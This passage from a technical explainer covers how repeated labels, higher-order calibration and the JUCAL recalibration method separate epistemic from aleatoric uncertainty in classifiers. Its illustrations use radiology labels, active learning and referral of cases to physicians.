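| Gaussian-process output layer, pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

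The ensemble's spread did not change when its error nearly tripled. The networks trained on single labels received the same two labels per image, but as separate examples, so the improvement came from pairing each image's labels. This is strong evidence for the method, at least where two labels from different people are independent.

The same idea works for text. In another experiment, a small language model learned to answer requests about digits of π with randomly chosen true statements. Its confidence in a statement $y$ is measured by $\hat p(y\mid x)/\hat p(y\mid y,x)$, which is 1 if seeing $y$ first does not change its probability. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, "That's the number six" had a confidence of 0.29 and "That's an even number" had 0.53. For a calibrated model, one minus the average confidence is an upper limit on the share of false statements, and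 the observed share was usually slightly below this limit. Because calibration was imperfect, confidence sometimes exceeded 1, and in rare cases, mostly for malformed sentences, it reached 10,000 or more.

### Matching the spread of label frequencies

Two labels give the variance of the true probabilities but not their whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues generalise to $k$ independent labels per input, which they call a k-snapshot. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if each distribution over probabilities it predicts matches the distribution of true probabilities across the inputs that receive that prediction. The average entropy of the prediction then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs, and the mutual information measures how much their true probabilities differ. The result assumes nothing about the data or whether the model is well specified.

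Their procedure starts from a finished classifier and needs no retraining:

1. Sort a set of held-out images into groups by the classifier's prediction.
2. Collect $k$ independent labels for each image, and record the share of labels in each class.
3. For a new image, find its group and output the group's whole collection of shares as the second-order distribution.
4. Split the entropy of that distribution in the usual way.

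With few labels per image, the last step counts noise as ignorance. Suppose every scan in a group is a true 50/50 case and has two labels. Half the scans will have one label of each kind, with an entropy of 0.693, and half will have two matching labels, with an entropy of 0. The aleatoric estimate is then 0.347 nats, half the true value. With ten labels per scan, it rises to 0.640. Measuring uncertainty by $4p(1-p)$ avoids this problem, because its average is exactly twice the rate at which two labels for the same scan disagree.

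Ahdritz and colleagues used half of CIFAR-10H for calibration and half for testing, and grouped the images into 100 groups by predicted class and its probability. The error of the aleatoric estimate fell as $k$ grew, and using more than two labels clearly helped. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or in close crops, but people identified them easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were largely poor or ambiguous, and annotators disagreed on them.

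The formal guarantee needs far more data than this. To get within 0.1 of the true distribution with 95% confidence, the paper's bound requires about 1,000 images per group with two classes and two labels per image, and nearly 13 million with ten classes and ten labels per image. These are worst-case figures, and 5,000 calibration images in total were enough for the experiment.

The guarantee also holds only on average across a group. A predictor that put every image into one group could satisfy it while counting all the differences between images as epistemic. Higher-order calibration therefore makes the split correct for a given set of groups, but the classifier still has to form useful ones.

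### Recording the source

Repeated labels can show whether a network has learned how often people disagree, but not why they disagree. For example, one radiologist always calls the borderline X-ray pneumonia and the other always calls it healthy. If the hospital picks a radiologist at random for each of two readings, the readings differ half the time and their covariance is 0, as with two coin flips. If the same radiologist gives both readings, they always agree and the covariance is 0.25. The difference between the two covariances is the variance due to the radiologist. If the hospital instead took one reading from each radiologist, the readings would always differ and the covariance would be −0.25. Independent draws cannot have a negative covariance, so this result would show that the labels were not drawn independently.

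If the hospital has recorded who gave each label, it can look for the source's effect without buying new readings. It trains two networks on the same examples, gives only one of them the radiologist's name as an extra input, and compares their log loss on held-out examples. If both networks fit well, the difference estimates how much of the uncertainty the source explains. For the two radiologists, adding the name lowers the loss on borderline images from 0.693 to 0. If coin flips had produced the labels, the loss would stay at 0.693. The examples must be held out because a flexible network can use any extra input to memorise its training labels. As a check, the hospital can repeat the comparison with randomly shuffled names, which should make the gain disappear.

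*Experts Don't Cheat* includes an experiment of this kind, in which an agent must cross a grid containing a frozen lake, and one random patch of the ice is unsafe. The training routes come from experts who always know where the patch is, but the network's input shows it only half the time. When the patch was visible, the network took shortcuts across the lake, as the experts did. When it was hidden, the network's confidence in those shortcuts was low, and rejecting low-confidence routes left only routes around the lake.

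The method detected the missing variable because both routes in each training pair had the same unsafe patch. If the patch had varied within pairs, knowing one route would not have helped predict the other, so the covariance would have been zero and the experts' different routes would have looked like harmless variation. Collecting pairs therefore helps find a hidden source only if the source stays fixed within each pair.

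### Adding more of the same, then something different

When nobody knows which variable is missing, an analyst can test which kind of data helps. This means training on the current data, then on twice as much of the same kind, and then on the current data plus a small batch of another kind, such as signed readings or scans from a second machine. The analyst evaluates all the resulting models on the same held-out examples.

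For the borderline X-ray, adding more unsigned readings leaves the held-out loss at 0.693, while adding a batch of signed readings, with the signer's name as an input, brings it close to 0. This drop appears in the total and aleatoric estimates. An analyst who watched only the epistemic estimate would miss it, because that estimate is already near zero after a hundred unsigned readings. Young's falsification test formalizes the step of adding more of the same data, for problems where the exact mutual information is available.

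The table lists what the tests would find for three causes of a 50% prediction, in their pure form.

| Cause | One rater reads twice | Two randomly drawn raters | Source added as input | More unsigned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance errors in labelling | Differ half the time | Differ half the time | No gain | No gain |
| Two raters with opposite fixed rules | Always agree | Differ half the time | Loss falls to 0 | No gain |
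| Clear images that the network cannot yet distinguish | Always agree | Always agree | No gain | Loss falls if the network can learn the difference |

If nothing helps, the labels may be random, but the network may also be too small or too heavily regularised to use the new data. Trying a more flexible model helps to tell which explanation is right.

### Adjusting the two terms separately

Collecting extra data takes time, so people often recalibrate a finished ensemble on ordinary labels. The common method, temperature scaling, makes the averaged prediction more or less confident everywhere. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants, $c_1$ for the confidence of each member and $c_2$ for the disagreement among them. If $f_m(x)$ are the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ is their average, the new prediction is

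$$\bar p(x)=\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2 f_m(x)}{c_1}\right).$$

A $c_2$ above 1 moves the members' logits further from their average. Suppose two members have log-odds of 4 and 0, so their average probability is 0.74. With $c_2=2$, the log-odds become 6 and −2, and the average probability drops to 0.56. If both members had log-odds of 2, nothing would change. JUCAL can therefore lower confidence where members disagree without lowering it elsewhere. It tries many pairs of constants and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on a calibration set.

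Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models for six text classification tasks, once with all the training data and once with a tenth of it. Compared with existing calibration methods, JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15% and the size of the label sets needed to cover the right answer by up to 20%. On most tasks, an ensemble of five models with JUCAL did better than an ensemble of fifty with temperature scaling.

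Heiss and colleagues also compared training on the full data with training on a tenth of it. For ensembles of fifty, the epistemic estimate after JUCAL was substantially lower with the full data on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate did not fall consistently. This fits the standard view better than Wimmer and colleagues' small-data results, although Heiss and colleagues did not test adding data of a different kind.

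A better log loss does not prove that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is right. Suppose two ensemble members output 0.7 and 0.3. Setting $c_2=3$ changes these to 0.93 and 0.07, which raises the mutual information from 0.082 to 0.432 nats. The average stays at 0.5, so the log loss is the same for any label. Bengs and colleagues found this limit, which arises because single labels can only test the average. JUCAL partly avoids it by using the same two constants for every input. The inputs where the average does change determine the constants, which JUCAL then applies to evenly split inputs too. This assumes that the ensemble's disagreement is wrong by a similar factor everywhere.

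JUCAL also cannot create disagreement when the ensemble members agree. If all members output 0.5 for the borderline X-ray, their logits are identical, so $c_2$ has no effect. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area, but not its location. With a well-fitted ensemble, JUCAL would leave the uncertainty caused by the missing location in the aleatoric estimate.

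### Labels that teach nothing

Confusing conflict with ignorance can waste a labelling budget. Suppose a hospital uses active learning with an ensemble whose members each memorise a different resample of the training data, so that contradictory labels keep the epistemic estimate high. Its unlabelled images include 2,000 borderline X-rays and 500 images of a rare fracture. If the estimate is higher for the borderline images, the hospital spends its whole budget of 1,000 labels on them. The labels come back evenly split, the members still disagree, and the next round selects more borderline images. The fracture images remain unlabelled, although a few dozen labels might have taught the ensemble to recognise the fracture.

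The hospital could prevent this with a small pilot, buying two labels from randomly drawn radiologists for each of twenty selected images. If the images were clear and the network had not learned them, the two labels would nearly always match. If the images were true 50/50 cases, the chance of all twenty pairs matching would be about one in a million. Forty labels are therefore enough to tell these extremes apart. If the labels often disagree, the hospital should stop buying ordinary labels for such images and look at who gave the labels. This rule applies to conflict between labels; when an image's features conflict, as in the work of Sharma and Bilgic, a label can be well worth its price.

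The pilot does not show how to divide a whole labeling budget. For example, 10,000 labels can cover 10,000 images once or 5,000 images twice. Ahdritz and colleagues leave the best balance and the use of their method in active learning as open questions.

### Referring a case to someone who knows no more

Many systems defer to a person when the network is uncertain. Suppose a network predicts 50% for 1,000 cases and refers them to a radiologist. Guessing would produce about 500 errors. If the radiologist can read the images with 95% accuracy, referral reduces the errors to about 50. If the outcome depends on something that the images don't show and the radiologist can't find out, there will still be about 500 errors, and the hospital will have paid for 1,000 readings. The network's total uncertainty is 0.693 nats per case in both situations, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

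One can measure whether people have better information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a test that pairs patients whose recorded data are identical and swaps the physicians' decisions within each pair. If physicians used only the recorded data, swaps would increase errors about as often as they reduced them. In 1,000 pairs, swapping decisions about hospitalisation increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2, an imbalance that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

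These physicians evidently had information the records lacked, perhaps from seeing the patient. The effect was modest. Each of those swaps changes the count by two errors, so swapping every pair would have added 80 errors among 2,000 patients, or four percentage points. Referral would have been worthwhile if four fewer errors per hundred patients justified the physicians' time. The test shows the physicians' advantage over the recorded data, so a hospital whose network uses more than those records would need to repeat it on cases its own network treats alike.

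### When a second label is unavailable or not independent

Some outcomes can't be sampled twice. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a patient has only one health outcome. A hospital can ask another doctor for an opinion, but the covariance then describes uncertainty about doctors' opinions, not about the patient's future. Repeated labels are easiest to get when a large model produces them to train a smaller one, because the large model can answer the same question any number of times.

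Two people may also give the same answer for reasons unrelated to the truth. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models this by letting similar experts share one source of random variation. The paper applies the model to 20,426 expert predictions about 1,560 images. On synthetic data, its algorithm recovered the groups of similar experts.

When one annotator's answers tend to repeat another's, the covariance between their labels is biased upward. Suppose an image is a true 50/50 case, but the second annotator repeats the first one's answer in 40% of cases, perhaps because both learned from the same guidelines, and answers independently in the rest. The labels then differ only 30% of the time, and the covariance is 0.10 instead of 0. The method would count two fifths of the noise as ignorance, and a program might keep buying labels as a result.

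A mistake that all annotators share is harder to detect, because it causes no disagreement in their labels. If every radiologist in the pool misreads a certain shadow as pneumonia, their labels will agree. A network that learns to predict those labels will have low total uncertainty, so its epistemic and aleatoric estimates will both be low. More readings from the same pool would repeat the mistake, and finding it would take a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test.
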